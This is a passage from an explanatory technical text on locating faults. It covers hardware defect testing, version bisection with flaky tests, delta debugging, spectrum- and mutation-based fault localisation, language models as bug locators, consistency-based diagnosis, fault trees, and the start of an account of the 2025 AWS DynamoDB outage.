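Clear interfaces also let engineers test a part without assembling the rest of the system. Alibaba tests its processors with 633 small programs, most of which exercise a single feature such as floating-point arithmetic or the cache. These tests found 90% of its known faulty processors before they entered service. On one of Google's server platforms, testing before service found only 12% of the defective machines. The overall defect rates were closer, at about 326 processors per million for Alibaba and 479 machines per million for Google.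 Alibaba's total includes only faults that its test programs caught. Google's covers defects of every kind and also includes machines that it identified in service from suspicious events and from checks inside its software, which made up 59% of the total. Alibaba's 90% is therefore weak evidence of how many faults its tests miss, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that some have slipped through.

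Testing a part alone works badly when the fault depends on what surrounds it. *ITHICA* (Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues, 2026) modified ordinary programs so that they execute an instruction twice and compare the results. If the results differ, the check has detected an error and identified the affected instruction before later steps can mask the error. On over 3,000 suspect or known defective servers at Google, these checks caught 39% more bad servers than checks on the same programs' final outputs.

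They analysed 100 defective servers. Only one produced errors when a test repeated a single instruction, while the others needed longer sequences, in some cases an entire program. Facebook was thus fortunate to end up with a 60-line program, and most such searches probably won't produce one so short. Finding a failing instruction also doesn't identify the damaged circuit, because the same defect often affected several types of instruction, at rates that differed by up to a factor of a million. In one case, a standard test aimed at vector instructions, which process several numbers at once, caught the faulty server. Instruction-level checks showed that other instructions in the same test were failing too, so the test result alone was not enough to blame the vector circuits.

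## Comparing runs that work with runs that fail

Facebook's engineers found core 59 by comparing runs that lost files with runs that did not. Programmers have automated this comparison in several ways, depending on whether the good and bad runs differ in the program's version, its input, or the lines of code that execute. These methods require a way to tell good runs from bad ones (an oracle) but not a description of how the program should work inside, so engineers can use them on software that no single person fully understands.

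### Searching the history of changes

Programmers usually keep their code in a version control system, which records every change in order. Suppose a test passed on last month's version of a program but fails today, and the team made 1,000 changes in between. Bisection tests the version halfway through. If that version fails, the change that broke the program is in the older half, and if it passes, the change is in the newer half. Each test halves the number of candidates. Because 2<sup>10</sup> is 1,024, about ten tests are enough to find one change in 1,000, and a million changes would take about 20. *Flake Aware Culprit Finding* (Henderson, Dorward and colleagues, 2023) traces the idea to a command that Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, appears to have written for the version control system Git in 2005.

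Even ten tests can take a long time if each one requires rebuilding a large program. Gao, Wüst and colleagues (2026), in *BISCEPTER*, point out that the middle version is the best one to test only if every change is equally likely to be faulty. They collected 8,172 bug reports that identified the faulty change from the Linux kernel, the MariaDB database and the GCC compiler, which translates source code into machine instructions. On average across the three projects, half of the faulty changes were in the newest 0.69% of the history at the time of the report. In a history of 200,000 changes, that is the newest 1,380, and ordinary bisection would take about seven tests to narrow the search to a group that small.

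Their tool uses the positions of changes that caused earlier failures to estimate where the next one is likely to be. It then tests the version that divides this probability in half, whereas ordinary bisection divides the number of changes in half. The tool needed 25.75% fewer tests on average and did better than ordinary bisection in 91.26% of cases. The true distribution may be less lopsided than the data suggest, because the data include only the changes that somebody has found, and recent changes are probably easier to find.

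Bisection assumes that every version before a certain change passes and every version from that change onwards fails. If programmers removed a fault and later reintroduced it, the search may end at either introduction. The change it finds may also not contain the fault. For example, a new feature might be the first to call an old function with a negative number, activating a fault that had been dormant there for years.

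Bisection could not find the origin of the shop's refund failure, because the relevant change was to the policy, not the assistant. If the engineers reran February's version of the assistant in March, it would still answer 60 days, so they would have no good version to start from.

### Unreliable tests

Programmers call a test flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails on the same version of the code. Suppose a fault shows in half of the runs of a faulty version, and engineers run each version five times and accept it as good only if it passes every time. A faulty version still passes all five runs with probability (1/2)<sup>5</sup>, or 1/32. Bisecting 1,000 changes takes ten such decisions. If all ten tested versions are faulty, the probability of at least one false pass is 1 − (31/32)<sup>10</sup>, or about 27%. This is the worst case, because a version without the fault always passes,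 which is the correct result. If five of the ten are faulty, the probability is about 15%.

A single false pass moves the search on to newer versions, all of which are faulty, and the search usually ends by wrongly identifying the change right after the false pass as the source of the fault. Engineers can catch this error by running the version just before the identified change many more times. If that version ever fails in the same way, the identified change did not introduce the fault.

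Running each version ten times instead of five would lower the worst case from 27% to about 1%. Rarer failures require far more runs. If the fault appears in only one run in 100, it takes about 345 runs to bring the chance of a false pass down to 1/32.

The number of repeats therefore has to suit the fault. Chromium (2018), the open-source project behind the Chrome browser, published a bisection tool for its JavaScript engine, V8. The tool first calibrates by rerunning the test on a version known to be bad until it finds a number of repeats that reveals the failure with enough confidence. It then steps back through the history, doubling the distance each time, until it reaches a good version, and bisects the range in between. According to V8's *Flake bisect* guide, calibration typically fails for extremely rare failures and for those that appear only when other tests run at the same time.

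In Google's main internal test system, a test may fail when nothing is wrong with the code. For example, another program on the same machine might slow the test down until it exceeds its time limit. Google also makes too many changes to run every test on each one, so it runs tests at selected versions. When a test fails, the cause could be any change made since it last passed. About 40% of the 13,600 test failures that Henderson and colleagues studied were not caused by any change.

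They found that when each test in a bisection is rerun several times, accuracy levels off while computing time keeps rising in proportion to the number of reruns. Their method assigns a probability to each change, and one to the possibility that no change caused the failure. Suppose there are three changes, the test fails by chance in 20% of runs, and the four possibilities start at 25% each. The engineers test the version that includes the first two changes, and it fails. This failure was certain if either of those changes is the cause, and had a 20% chance if the cause is the third change or no change at all. Bayes' rule multiplies each starting probability by the chance of failure under that possibility, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. The first two changes rise to 42% each, and the other two possibilities fall to 8% each. The engineers then test a version that divides the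 probability roughly in half.

Google's production system gives a change a higher starting probability of having caused the failure if the files it touches are close to the test in the code's dependency graph. The system also assigns a probability that no change caused the failure, based on how often earlier failures were real. For a flaky test, the first step is therefore often to rerun it on the version where it failed, which is the most efficient way to discover that nothing broke.

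Every variant of this method was more accurate than bisection, even when bisection ran each test eight times per version. Most of the improvement came from failures that no change had caused. When a change had caused the failure, the production variant found it only slightly more often than single-run bisection did (about 97.5% of the time, compared with about 96.1%). The production variant also used fewer test runs than any form of bisection except the single-run one. However, the comparison may have favoured the method, because the test cases came from conclusions that Google's system had reached by the same method and a separate program had verified.

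The method would work badly on the fault that appears in half of runs. Henderson and colleagues treat a pass as proof that a version is good, so a pass sets to zero the probability that each change up to that version caused the fault, and no later failure can raise it. One pass by a faulty version would therefore permanently rule out the change that caused the fault. To search for an intermittent fault, one would have to replace the zero with the probability that a faulty version passes.

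The verifying program deals with some of these mistakes by rerunning the test at least eight times for each check. It rejects a conclusion if the test ever passes on the suspected version or never passes on the version just before it. It also repeats the whole check 17 hours later, because some tests depend on the time of day or on something else outside the code. If that outside condition changes during a bisection, the bisection will identify whichever change it was testing at the time as the cause.

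Recognising flaky tests by reading their code would take fewer resources. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* (2026) examined three detectors that try this and concluded that a test's code often lacks the necessary information. It recommends asking whether a particular failure was due to chance and how likely the test is to fail in its current environment. Google's probability that no change caused the failure answers the first question.

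### Shrinking the input

A programmer may have only one version of a program and a large input that makes it crash. In July 1999, the Mozilla browser project had more than 370 open bug reports that nobody had simplified, many presumably involving whole web pages. It offered a signed T-shirt to volunteers who reduced 20 of them, each to the smallest page that still caused the failure. Zeller and Hildebrandt showed how to automate this reduction with a method called delta debugging in *Simplifying and Isolating Failure-Inducing Input* (2002).

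The algorithm first cuts the failing input in half and tests each half alone. If one half still makes the program fail, the algorithm discards the other and starts again on what is left. If neither does, it cuts the input into four pieces, tests each piece alone, and then tests the input with each piece removed in turn. If the program still fails without a piece, the algorithm drops that piece. When no test at this size produces a failure, the algorithm cuts the pieces in half again. It stops when each piece is a single line or character and removing any one of them makes the failure disappear.

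Suppose a web page has eight lines, and the browser crashes only if lines 1, 7 and 8 are all present. Neither half of the page causes the crash alone, and neither does any pair of neighbouring lines. Removing lines 1 and 2 stops the crash, but removing lines 3 and 4 doesn't, so the algorithm discards lines 3 and 4. It discards lines 5 and 6 for the same reason. No pair of the remaining four lines causes the crash, so the algorithm tries single lines and finds that it can remove only line 2. In *Isolating Failure-Inducing Input*, an earlier manuscript of the paper, Zeller works through this pattern and counts 19 different tests.

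The number of tests delta debugging needs depends on how the failure is spread over the input. In the best case, a single element causes the failure and every piece that contains it fails, so the search works like bisection and needs at most 2 log<sub>2</sub> *n* tests for *n* elements. The worst case is *n*² + 3*n* tests. For an input of 1,000 lines, the best case is about 20 tests and the worst is 1,003,000. Even the worst case is far below 2<sup>*n*</sup>, the number of subsets one would have to test to be sure of finding the smallest failing input. Delta debugging guarantees only that no single element can be removed from its result without losing the failure. Removing two at once might still leave an input that fails, so the result may not be the smallest.

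In one of the paper's cases, the Mozilla browser crashed while printing a page. The user reported steps that included changing the print margins and printing twice. Zeller and Hildebrandt recorded 95 user actions, and the algorithm cut these to three: opening the print dialogue, pressing the mouse button on "Print" and releasing it. It then cut the page from 896 lines to a single line that defined a selection list. The two reductions took 139 test runs and 35 minutes on a computer of the time. Reducing that line character by character showed that the tag opening the list was enough to crash the browser.

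A second case was slower because the algorithm had no knowledge of the input's structure. A C program of 755 characters crashed the GCC compiler. Two tests cut it to 188 characters, but reaching 77 characters took another 731 tests, because removing single characters mostly produced invalid C. The total of 733 tests is still far below the worst case of about 572,000 for an input of this length.

The oracle has to recognise the original failure, not just any failure. Zeller used the algorithm to shrink random input that crashed a text formatter. Only two or three characters were left, but they caused a different crash from the original one. When the oracle also required the crash to happen at the same place in the program, more than 50 characters were left.

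An intermittent fault does less harm here than in bisection. The algorithm discards a piece only after the program has failed without it, so a false pass makes the algorithm keep an unnecessary piece, but the result can still cause the failure. If the program can also fail for unrelated reasons, the algorithm might discard a piece that matters.

If a similar input works, the algorithm can shrink the failing input and enlarge the working one at the same time until the difference between them is as small as possible. On the line from the Mozilla page, this took 7 tests instead of 26. Zeller and Hildebrandt apply the method to any circumstances that affect a run, not just text. For the GCC crash, they searched 31 compiler options and found two that each prevented it. But Zeller acknowledges that none of these tests identified the place in GCC's code that caused the crash. A developer who replays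 an AI agent's run with one step changed is making the same kind of comparison between runs.

### Scoring lines of code

Spectrum-based localisation looks for a fault by recording which lines execute in each test. A line that runs in many failing tests and few passing ones is more suspicious than a line that runs in all of them. The method uses one of several formulas to turn these counts into a score for each line, then ranks the lines from highest score to lowest.

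For a given line, let *f* be the number of failing tests that run it and *p* the number of passing tests that run it. Let *F* and *P* be the total numbers of failing and passing tests. Three well-known formulas, as Pearson, Campos and colleagues (2017), in *Evaluating and improving fault localization*, give them, are:

- Tarantula: (*f*/*F*) / (*f*/*F* + *p*/*P*)
- Ochiai: *f* / √(*F* × (*f* + *p*))
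- DStar: *f*² / (*p* + *F* − *f*)

DStar's exponent can vary, but researchers have studied the value 2 most. DStar scores can exceed 1, so only their order matters. Suppose 2 of a program's tests fail and 8 pass, and three of its lines have the following records.

| | Line A | Line B | Line C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failing tests that run it (of 2) | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Passing tests that run it (of 8) | 1 | 8 | 0 |
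| Tarantula | 0.89 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Ochiai | 0.82 | 0.45 | 0.71 |
| DStar | 4.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Tarantula ranks line C first, while Ochiai and DStar rank line A first. Tarantula compares the share of failing tests that run a line with the share of passing tests that do. No passing test runs line C, so it gets the highest possible score even though only one of the two failing tests runs it. Ochiai and DStar lower a line's score for each failing test that doesn't run it. This penalty reduces line C's score more than running in one passing test reduces line A's.

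If one faulty line caused both failures, it can't be line C, which never ran in one of them, so line A is the better suspect. If the failures have separate causes, line C may well have caused one of them, and Tarantula's order is more useful. A programmer can't tell from the counts alone which situation applies.

All three formulas put line B last, which could also be a mistake. Suppose line B calculates a discount and is wrong only for orders above £100. It runs in every test, but only the two tests with large orders fail. A line's score depends on whether it ran, not on what it computed. Lines that always run together also get the same score, so the method can't separate them.

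Programmers can combine these scores with the history of changes. *Identifying Bug Inducing Commits by Combining Fault Localisation and Code Change Histories* (2025) ranks commits by how suspicious they are, and in its experiments this took fewer test runs than ordinary bisection. Like Gao's tool, the method starts the search where the fault is more likely to be, but it uses evidence from the current failure instead of past ones.

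### Slices and deliberate changes

An older method, program slicing, starts from a variable that has a wrong value and works backwards to every statement that could have affected it. If an invoice shows the wrong total, the slice contains the statements that calculate prices, tax and discounts, but not those that print the address. Parnin and Orso (2011), in *Are Automated Debugging Techniques Actually Helping Programmers?*, explain that the faulty statement must be in the slice, so the programmer can ignore everything else. However, most realistic slices are too large to help much. Dynamic slicing keeps only the statements that could have affected the value in one run, but the slices are often still large, and Parnin and Orso wrote that programmers rarely used slicing in practice.

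A good interface can make slicing more useful. Whyline lets a user click on part of a program's display and ask, for instance, why a rectangle is blue, then shows the statements responsible. Parnin and Orso describe an experiment in which 20 people worked on two real bugs in a 150,000-line program. Those using Whyline finished twice as fast as those using an ordinary debugger.

Mutation-based localisation makes small changes to a line, such as replacing a plus sign with a minus sign, and reruns the tests after each one. A line is suspicious if changing it affects the failing tests more than the passing ones. Of the two best-known techniques, MUSE counts an effect only when a test switches between failing and passing, while Metallaxis counts any difference in a test's outcome, including a new error message. Mutation is closer to the but-for test than counting which lines ran, because it shows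 what happens when the line is different. It could move the discount calculation on line B up from last place, since changing that line would alter the result for large orders.

Mutation-based techniques take a lot of processor time because the tests have to run again for every change. Pearson and colleagues needed over 100,000 hours of it to apply them to 3,390 faults. Yang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial Application of Deep Learning based Fault Localization with Mutation Features*, used the results of mutation to train a neural network that locates faults in South Korean defence software. Preparing the training data for a system of about 10,000 lines could take over 300 days of processor time. They cut the time for their defence systems from 7,508 hours to 1,907, mainly by making fewer changes per line and changing only the lines that a spectrum-based formula already ranked as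 suspicious.

### Artificial faults and real ones

Researchers need programs with known faults to compare these methods, and they have mostly made the faults themselves by altering correct code. Pearson and colleagues tested whether results from these artificial faults hold for mistakes programmers actually make. They took 310 real faults from open-source Java programs, along with the developers' corrections. They made 2,995 artificial faults by altering the corrected lines, so both kinds were in the same parts of the same programs.

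Seven of ten claims from earlier research that one technique was better than another held up when retested on artificial faults, although most of the differences were negligible. None of the ten held up on real faults, where the technique claimed to be worse did better in four cases and the other six showed no statistically significant difference.

The main measure was how far down the ranked list the first faulty statement came, as a fraction of all the statements. Metallaxis was the best of seven techniques on artificial faults, with an average of 0.043. On real faults its average was 0.075, and DStar (0.040), Ochiai (0.041) and Tarantula (0.043) all did better. MUSE came last on both, with averages of 0.078 on artificial faults and 0.206 on real ones. In a program of 10,000 statements, a score of 0.04 means that about 400 statements rank above the fault or level with it.

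Mutation-based methods have an unfair advantage with artificial faults. If a researcher creates a fault by changing a plus sign to a minus sign, the method will eventually try changing it back, and every failing test will pass. One small change almost never repairs a real fault. About 10% of the real faults involved statements that the mutation tool could not alter, so those statements ended up at the bottom of the list. These low rankings account for much of Metallaxis's poor average. On a typical real fault it was slightly better than the others, so the choice between them depends on how much an occasional very bad ranking matters.

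Among spectrum-based methods, the choice of formula made little difference. Tarantula and Ochiai gave different results for lines A and C, but the difference between them was negligible over the 310 real faults. Pearson and colleagues found that the formula explained at most 2% of the variation in scores that was not due to the faults themselves. Researchers had concentrated on improving the formula, although it was one of the least important parts of the method.

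Real faults, unlike those made by altering one line, can consist of missing code. In 30% of cases, the developers' correction only added code, such as a check for an empty file, and no existing line was wrong. Neither a spectrum nor a slice can include a line that doesn't exist, so the rule that the faulty statement must be in the slice doesn't help. Pearson and colleagues worked out by hand every place where the missing code could go and counted a technique as successful if it pointed to any of them. A successful technique shows the programmer where code could be added, but the programmer still has to notice what is missing.

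### Whether rankings help programmers

Researchers who use scores of this kind assume that a programmer reads down the list from the top and recognises the fault on reaching it. Parnin and Orso tested this assumption with 34 graduate students, some of whom had worked in industry. Each student had two programs to debug, a version of Tetris with about 2,400 lines and the library NanoXML with about 4,400. They had a spectrum-based ranking for one part of the work and ordinary debugging tools for the other.

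The ranking helped the more experienced participants find the fault faster in the easier task but gave them no benefit in the harder one. Most participants searched the list for lines that matched their own idea of what was wrong instead of following its order, so moving the faulty line up from tenth place to fifth would have made little difference to them.

Parnin and Orso call the other half of the assumption "perfect bug understanding". A programmer may not be able to tell that a faulty line is wrong without knowing the values in memory or what ran before it. Understanding the cause usually means rerunning the program with other inputs and following values from one part to another, which a ranked list does not support. Parnin and Orso describe their study as preliminary, and its two small programs can't show how professionals would use a ranking on a large system. Still, the result is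 a reason to distrust any evaluation that reports only how high the faulty line ranked.

### Language models that locate bugs

A language model can read source code and a description of a failure, with or without test results, and name the lines most likely to be wrong. *Survey on learning-based dynamic fault localization* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems that learn from test runs, ranging from traditional machine learning to large language models. The research improves either the data these systems learn from or how they score the code. Engineers have also applied language models to cloud service incidents, where the evidence is mainly telemetry.

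Language models can also serve as the oracle in bisection. *Time Travel* (2025) combines a language model with Git's bisect command. It argues that good and bad versions often differ in behaviour that a simple pass-or-fail test doesn't capture, and that versions rarely divide into good ones followed by bad ones. A model's mistakes would add up over the search as false passes do. If it misjudged one version in 32, the chance of at least one mistake in ten decisions would again be 27%. That figure would no longer apply only in the worst case, because a model can also judge a good version to be bad. Asking it five times may not help much, since it may misread the same code in the same way each time.

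A model can find an answer more easily when somebody has already written it down. Gao and colleagues used a small language model to read their bug reports and pick out the commit that the discussion identified as the cause. They inspected the first 100 results for each project and found no false positives. But the developers had already located the commit, so this result is not evidence that the model could have found it from the code.

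A language model might be better than a spectrum at locating missing code. It can compare a function with similar ones in its training data and suggest that a check is absent, without needing a line to have run, but only if the check is a common one. If the shop's refund program never checks how long ago the customer received the goods, a model may notice that there is no time limit, but it can't know that the limit should be 30 days without the policy. Evaluators would have to accept every suitable place for the missing code, as Pearson and colleagues did, or they would mark some correct answers as wrong.

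High scores are also hard to interpret because the test problems or their solutions may have been in the model's training data, a problem called benchmark contamination. The faults that Pearson and colleagues used came from Defects4J, a public collection that contains the faulty and corrected versions of each program. A model trained on public code may have memorized the corrections and could then identify the right line from memory, so its score would be weak evidence of how it would perform on a company's private code. The fairest test uses faults that programmers found after the model's training data ended.

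Private code avoids this problem, but researchers may not have access to records of its past defects. Yang and colleagues worked on defence software that was not public, and security rules kept them from seeing its defect records, so they built their data set by injecting artificial faults into the code. Their network, which is not a language model, ranked the faulty function first in 90.97% of cases. Given the results of Pearson and colleagues, that figure may not hold for real faults. Yang and colleagues also report one real problem, in a commercial testing tool, for which the faulty function's average rank was 2.2.

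Even without contamination, a benchmark may contain accidental clues. *How Far Are We from Detecting Flaky Tests?* found that such clues in widely used collections of flaky tests had inflated detectors' scores. Some collections used corrected versions of flaky tests as their examples of reliable ones, so a detector could score well by recognising signs of a correction. A model that locates bugs could benefit from similar clues if the faulty programs in its benchmark differed from ordinary code in some way unrelated to the fault.

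## Deducing the faulty part from a description of the system

Comparing runs can locate a fault that nobody understands, but it takes many runs. A technician repairing a circuit board may have only one board and one set of wrong readings. The technician usually does have the design, which describes the parts, how each should behave and how they connect. Reiter (1987), in *A Theory of Diagnosis from First Principles*, and de Kleer and Williams (1987), in *Diagnosing Multiple Faults*, independently worked out how to deduce the faulty part from such a description.

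Consistency-based diagnosis starts from the assumption that every part works. If this assumption contradicts the readings, at least one part must be faulty. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts for which dropping the assumption removes every contradiction. The system description only has to cover correct behaviour, so nobody needs to list the ways a part can break.

### A circuit with five parts

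Both papers work through the same small circuit. It has three multipliers, M1, M2 and M3, and each receives a 2 and a 3, so each should output 6. Adder A1 adds the outputs of M1 and M2, and adder A2 adds the outputs of M2 and M3, so both adders should output 12. The technician measures 10 at A1 and 12 at A2, and has not yet measured the multipliers.

If M1, M2 and A1 all worked, A1 would output 12. It outputs 10, so at least one of the three is faulty. De Kleer and Williams use the term "conflict" for a set of parts that cannot all be working.

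The correct reading at A2 leads to another conflict. Suppose M1, A1, M3 and A2 all work. M1 then outputs 6, and since A1 outputs 10, M2 must output 4. M3 outputs 6, so A2 should add 4 and 6 and output 10. It outputs 12, so at least one of M1, A1, M3 and A2 is faulty.

A diagnosis has to include at least one part from each conflict. M1 and A1 are each in both conflicts, so a fault in either one alone would explain the readings. M2 is only in the conflict with M1 and A1, so it has to be combined with a part from the other conflict, either M3 or A2. This gives four diagnoses: M1 alone, A1 alone, M2 with M3, and M2 with A2.

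M2 can't be the only faulty part because its output goes to both adders. If it supplied 4 and everything else worked, both totals would be 10. A2 could show 12 only if M3 output 8 or A2 added 2 too many.

Reiter states the rule in logic. SD is the description of the system, OBS is the readings, and AB(*c*) means that part *c* is abnormal. A diagnosis is a minimal set of parts Δ for which SD, OBS and "not AB(*c*)" for every part *c* outside Δ are consistent. A hitting set for a collection of sets shares at least one member with each of them. Reiter proved that the diagnoses are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the conflicts. His published procedure could miss some diagnoses under certain conditions, and Greiner, Smith and Wilkerson later corrected it.

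### Choosing the next measurement

To choose between the four diagnoses, the technician can measure the output of a multiplier. Each diagnosis predicts what the measurement will show.

| Faulty parts | Output of M1 | Output of M2 | Output of M3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| A1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| M2 and M3 | 6 | 4 | 8 |
| M2 and A2 | 6 | 4 | 6 |

De Kleer and Williams suppose that each part fails independently with a probability of 1%. A fault in one particular part alone is then 99 times as likely as a fault in both that part and one particular other. After the two readings at the adders, M1 and A1 each have a 47.8% probability of being the only faulty part. Measuring the output of M1 would distinguish between these two possibilities, while M2 and M3 would very probably both read 6, which would not help the technician choose between them.

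De Kleer and Williams choose what to measure using entropy, which measures how uncertain we still are. If the candidates have probabilities *p*<sub>1</sub>, *p*<sub>2</sub> and so on, the entropy is −Σ *p*<sub>*i*</sub> log *p*<sub>*i*</sub>. With only two candidates at 50% each and logarithms to base 2, the entropy is 1. Measuring M1 would reduce it to 0, and measuring M2 would leave it at 1. The best measurement leaves the lowest entropy on average. Taking all the candidates into account, they score each measurement on a scale where 0 is ideal and 1 means no information. M1 scores 0.28, M2 0.94 and M3 0.97.

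On a simple chain of parts, the rule gives the same result as bisection. If a signal passes through four identical components and comes out wrong, the best place to measure is in the middle. But if the first component has a 2.5% chance of failing and the others 1% each, the best place is just after the first. Gao and colleagues' bisection tool shifts its tests towards recent versions for the same reason.

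Suppose the technician measures M1 and gets 6. The probability that A1 is the only faulty part is now 94.2%. De Kleer and Williams suggest that a search can stop when one candidate approaches a threshold such as 90%, although the threshold should be higher if a wrong diagnosis would have serious consequences. In their example, stopping here would give the wrong diagnosis, because A1 works. The faulty parts are M2, whose output is 2 too low, and A2, whose output is 2 too high for its inputs, so the two errors cancel. Measuring M2 gives 4, which proves that M2 and at least one other part are faulty. Measuring M3 then gives 6, which shows that A2 is faulty too. The probability that M2 and A2 are the only faulty parts is now 97.0%.

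De Kleer and Williams chose this case because it is unusual, and 94.2% was a reasonable figure given their assumptions. But the figure depends on parts failing independently. If a power surge can damage several parts at once, pairs of faults are more likely than calculated. The method could allow for this, but they point out that it would need a lot of data on which parts fail together.

### Fault trees

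Engineers can apply the same reasoning before anything has failed by drawing a fault tree. They put an unwanted event at the top and work down to the failures that could cause it. An OR gate means that any one of the events below it is enough to cause the event above it, and an AND gate means that all of them have to happen.

Suppose a machine receives its cooling water through one valve from two pumps, and either pump can supply enough. In the fault tree, the top event is that no water arrives. An OR gate below it has two inputs, the valve sticking closed and an AND gate that joins the failures of the two pumps. A minimal cut set is a combination of failures that is just enough to cause the top event. This tree has two, the valve sticking closed and both pumps failing together.

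Suppose the water has already stopped and we want to diagnose why. The valve and pump 1 can't both be working, and neither can the valve and pump 2. The minimal hitting sets of these two conflicts are the valve alone and both pumps together, which are also the minimal cut sets.

The cut sets also show where a design is weak. If each part has a 1% chance of failing independently, the chance of losing the water is 1 − 0.99 × 0.9999, or about 1.01%. Nearly all of this comes from the valve, so a third pump would barely help. IEEE's *Fault Tree Analysis* calls a cut set with only one member a single point of failure. If both pumps share a power supply, that supply is another single point of failure, but only an engineer who knows it is shared will include it in the tree.

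A fault tree is built before a failure happens, so it can't use readings from that failure. In a tree for "A1's output is wrong", M2 alone would be a cut set, since a faulty M2 is enough to make A1's total wrong. The technician could rule out M2 as the sole fault only because A2's output was 12. After a failure, the tree provides a first list of suspects, and the readings shorten it.

Aerospace engineers were using fault trees by the mid-1960s. Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues (2002) report in *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* that a calculation early in the Apollo project gave such a low probability of returning astronauts from the Moon that it discouraged NASA from further such calculations. The agency relied mainly on qualitative methods until after the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. In the nuclear industry, the Three Mile Island accident of 1979 prompted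 engineers to adopt probabilistic risk assessment, which relies heavily on fault trees. The US nuclear regulator's *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981) became a standard reference in other industries as well, and NASA's 2002 handbook updates it for aerospace. Stamatelatos and colleagues warn that a combination of common, nearly harmless events is often more dangerous than a single rare one. Engineers could easily miss such combinations, which are cut sets with several members, if they examined each part separately.

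### Faults that look the same

A technician can measure almost any point on a circuit board, but the operator of a large building has only the installed sensors. Sampath, Sengupta and colleagues (1996) studied heating and ventilation systems in *Failure Diagnosis Using Discrete-Event Models*. Alarms in these systems arrive from all over the building, and most parts are hard to reach, so an engineer needs to know where a fault is before opening anything up.

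In one of their examples, a pump pushes water through a valve. When the controller has opened the valve and started the pump, the sensors should read as follows.

| Condition | Flow sensor | Pressure sensor at the pump |
|---|---|---|
| Both parts work | Flow | Pressure |
| Pump has stopped | No flow | No pressure |
| Valve is stuck closed | No flow | Pressure |

With only the flow sensor, the engineers couldn't tell a stopped pump from a stuck valve. The pressure sensor lets them distinguish the two. If both faults occurred at once, though, they would discover the stuck valve only after repairing the pump, because a stopped pump produces no pressure whether or not the valve is stuck.

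Sampath and colleagues call a system diagnosable if operators can always eventually detect a fault from the system's records. Operators see only the commands and sensor readings, so a fault is diagnosable if, after a bounded number of further events, every run that could have produced the same record also contains that fault. If a run without the fault could go on producing the same record indefinitely, no analysis of the record can show whether the fault occurred. Where several faults have the same effect, engineers can treat them as one type and ask only whether a fault of that type has occurred.

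A valve that is stuck closed causes no trouble until somebody tries to open it. Sampath and colleagues therefore also define a weaker condition, under which a fault needs to be detectable only after an event that uses the faulty part, such as the command "open valve".

To check a design, engineers model every state the system can be in, with and without faults. From this they construct a second model, the diagnoser, which keeps a list of the states that are possible given the record so far and the faults each implies. If every state on the list implies the same type of fault, a fault of that type has occurred. Before building the system, engineers can also search the diagnoser for loops in which the list could remain ambiguous forever.

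Sampath and colleagues found such a loop in a version of the example where the pump never fails. The controller opens the valve, starts the pump, stops the pump, closes the valve and begins again. A valve that is stuck open differs from a working one only when it should be closed. But the pump is always off at that point, so there is no flow or pressure whether or not the valve is stuck, and the system could repeat this cycle for years without revealing the fault.

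A sensor that shows the valve's position would solve the problem, and a different order of commands might too. If the controller closed the valve before stopping the pump, continued flow would show that the valve was stuck open, provided the pump can safely run against a closed valve briefly. Sampath, Lafortune and Teneketzis (1998), in *Active Diagnosis of Discrete-Event Systems*, observe that engineers often design the controller and the diagnostic system separately, without asking whether it will be possible to locate faults. They propose designing the two together.

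### When the description is wrong or incomplete

All these deductions depend on a correct description. Suppose somebody has wired the five-part circuit wrongly, so that M1 receives two 2s instead of a 2 and a 3. M1 correctly outputs 4, A1 outputs 10 and A2 outputs 12. A faulty M1 would produce the same readings, so the technician replaces M1, and the failure remains. Listing the connections as parts that can be faulty solves this problem, but adds many more candidates.

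Software seldom comes with a description of this kind, and for the inside of a neural network, nobody has one.

The 1987 version of the method also assumes that a part behaves the same way throughout the investigation. De Kleer and Williams acknowledge that this excludes intermittent faults and parts with memory, whose output depends on what happened earlier. Sampath and colleagues use models that cover sequences of events and can include sensors among the parts that may fail.

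A description of only correct behaviour places no limit on what a faulty part might do, so a diagnosis may require a part to fail in a physically impossible way. Reiter's logic allows engineers to add known types of failure, for instance that a faulty resistor is either open or short-circuited. An earlier program, SOPHIE, used lists of such failures, assumed to be complete, to rule parts out. If the readings did not fit any of the listed failures for a part, SOPHIE concluded that the part was working. If the list omitted the failure that had actually happened, SOPHIE would wrongly rule out the faulty part.

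### The number of possible diagnoses

If each part is either working or faulty, five parts have 2<sup>5</sup>, or 32, possible combinations, and 30 parts have more than a billion. De Kleer and Williams avoid listing them all by recording only the minimal candidates. They report that the work tends to grow with the square or cube of the number of parts, because most failures involve one, two or three parts, although it still grows exponentially in the worst case. Even so, a system of 1,000 parts has 499,500 possible pairs and about 166 million groups of three.

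It helps to search for the most probable candidates first and to ignore large groups of faults. But each step may require a program to check whether a set of assumptions is consistent with the readings, which can be slow. *DynamicHS* (2020), which applies Reiter's method to collections of logical statements in which some statement is wrong, notes that the running time depends largely on the number and difficulty of these checks. Models of behaviour over time also grow quickly. Sampath and colleagues combined six component models of a nitric acid cooling system into one model with 646 states and 1,764 transitions.

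In a layered system, an engineer can keep the search small by treating each large module as a single part, running the diagnosis on the modules, and looking inside one only if it appears in a conflict. De Kleer and Williams recommend this for very large devices, although they had not implemented it. It works only if the description of each module includes every way it affects the others. In Facebook's network fault, small differences in the timing of the cache servers influenced which cables carried the traffic. An engineer who described the servers and switches only by their intended interfaces would have left that out.

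## Tracing failures through cloud services

Shortly before midnight Pacific time on 19 October 2025, programs in the Northern Virginia region of Amazon Web Services (AWS) could no longer open new connections to DynamoDB, a database that AWS runs for its customers and for many of its own services. The disruption lasted more than 14 hours. According to heise online's *AWS Outage* (2025), it interrupted Amazon's Prime streaming and made the messaging app Signal unavailable for hours.

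AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) places the first fault in the software that manages DynamoDB's entries in DNS, the address look-up service. A program called the Planner regularly produces a new plan listing the machines that should receive DynamoDB's traffic. Three copies of a second program, the Enactor, apply these plans independently, so that losing one copy does no harm. Before an Enactor starts work, it checks that its plan is newer than the last one applied, but it doesn't check again.

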